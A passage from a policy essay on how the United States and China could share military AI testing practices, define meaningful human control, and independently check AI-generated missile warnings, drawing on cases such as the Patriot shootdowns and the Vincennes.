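A more useful promise by the United States and China would be to check any AI-generated warning against a sensor that the model had not used, and to tell leaders the result of that check separately. Neither country could easily confirm that the other was doing this, but each would have a selfish reason to do it anyway, since launching because of a false alarm could lead to its own destruction.

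Jeong and Yeo, in *Preventing Blind Trust*, want the American and Chinese presidents to extend the principle of human control to all military AI. They also suggest that the two countries agree on what "meaningful human control" means, because unofficial talks have not yet produced a shared glossary. The definition matters more than the declaration, because both countries could sign without changing how they use military AI if "control" only requires a person to press a button.

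### Shared testing standards

Experts from rival countries have made more progress on testing than their governments have. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises a white paper that American, Indian, European and Chinese experts worked on for nearly two years. The white paper is not binding because it came from an unofficial dialogue.

The white paper lists 22 practices. Several correspond closely to failures in earlier cases:

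- **Test people and AI together.** Patriot's testers assumed that crews would catch the software's mistakes.
- **Look for new hazards before using a system in a new setting.** The Army sent Patriot into skies crowded with friendly aircraft, which its designers had not planned for.
- **Keep checking that a system in use still meets its goals.** Officers who used Lavender do not mention a new accuracy check after the army lowered the threshold.
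- **Identify possible catastrophic errors in advance, above all in strategic command systems.** A false missile warning is the clearest example.

The experts also call for special attention to the known limits of language models, and for caution until states have more experience with military AI. There is no evidence yet that the paper has changed how any military tests its systems. But Chinese and American specialists were able to agree on fairly detailed wording, and the two governments could adopt some of it without a treaty.

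Other practices on the list would have governments cooperate by sharing lessons about testing, setting standards for investigating serious incidents and publishing parts of their test procedures. Jeong and Yeo suggest a more modest approach, in which each country improves its own training and then uses the cases and lessons from it in unofficial talks. That would be easy to start, because good teaching cases such as the Vincennes and the 2003 Patriot shootdowns are already public.

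Rival countries have a reason to share testing methods because each can suffer from the other's mistakes. If American analysts had tested their chatbot properly, Chinese sailors would have been less likely to face an armed boarding party. The United States would also benefit if better testing kept Chinese warning systems from misidentifying harmless objects as missiles.

Militaries also have reasons for secrecy. An enemy that read that a detector fails in heavy rain would know when to move its launchers. Opponents can exploit even small weaknesses. ARI cites research in which a few pieces of tape on a stop sign made image-recognition software read it as a speed limit sign. A full model card would reveal such weaknesses to enemies as well as analysts.

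Sharing testing methods can also improve a rival's weapons. The United States would benefit if China's missile-warning software became more accurate, but not if its anti-ship targeting did. A general method for testing image recognition could improve both. Trust is also a problem, because a government could publish an impressive test procedure and not follow it, or praise careful testing in the hope of slowing its rival down.

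These objections apply much more to results than to methods. A government can explain how it plants errors in an exercise and counts how many the operators catch without revealing the count. Governments could exchange methods first, and share results only for systems that each wants the other to have working reliably, such as missile warning and the identification of civilian ships and aircraft. They could also describe old incidents after fixing the fault.

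The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in 1972, when they agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft at sea. Their navies met every year to discuss incidents, which they could do without revealing much because both sides had usually seen what happened. An AI error is harder to discuss this way. China could have seen American aircraft approaching the cargo ship, but not the chatbot's answer or the secret intelligence behind it.
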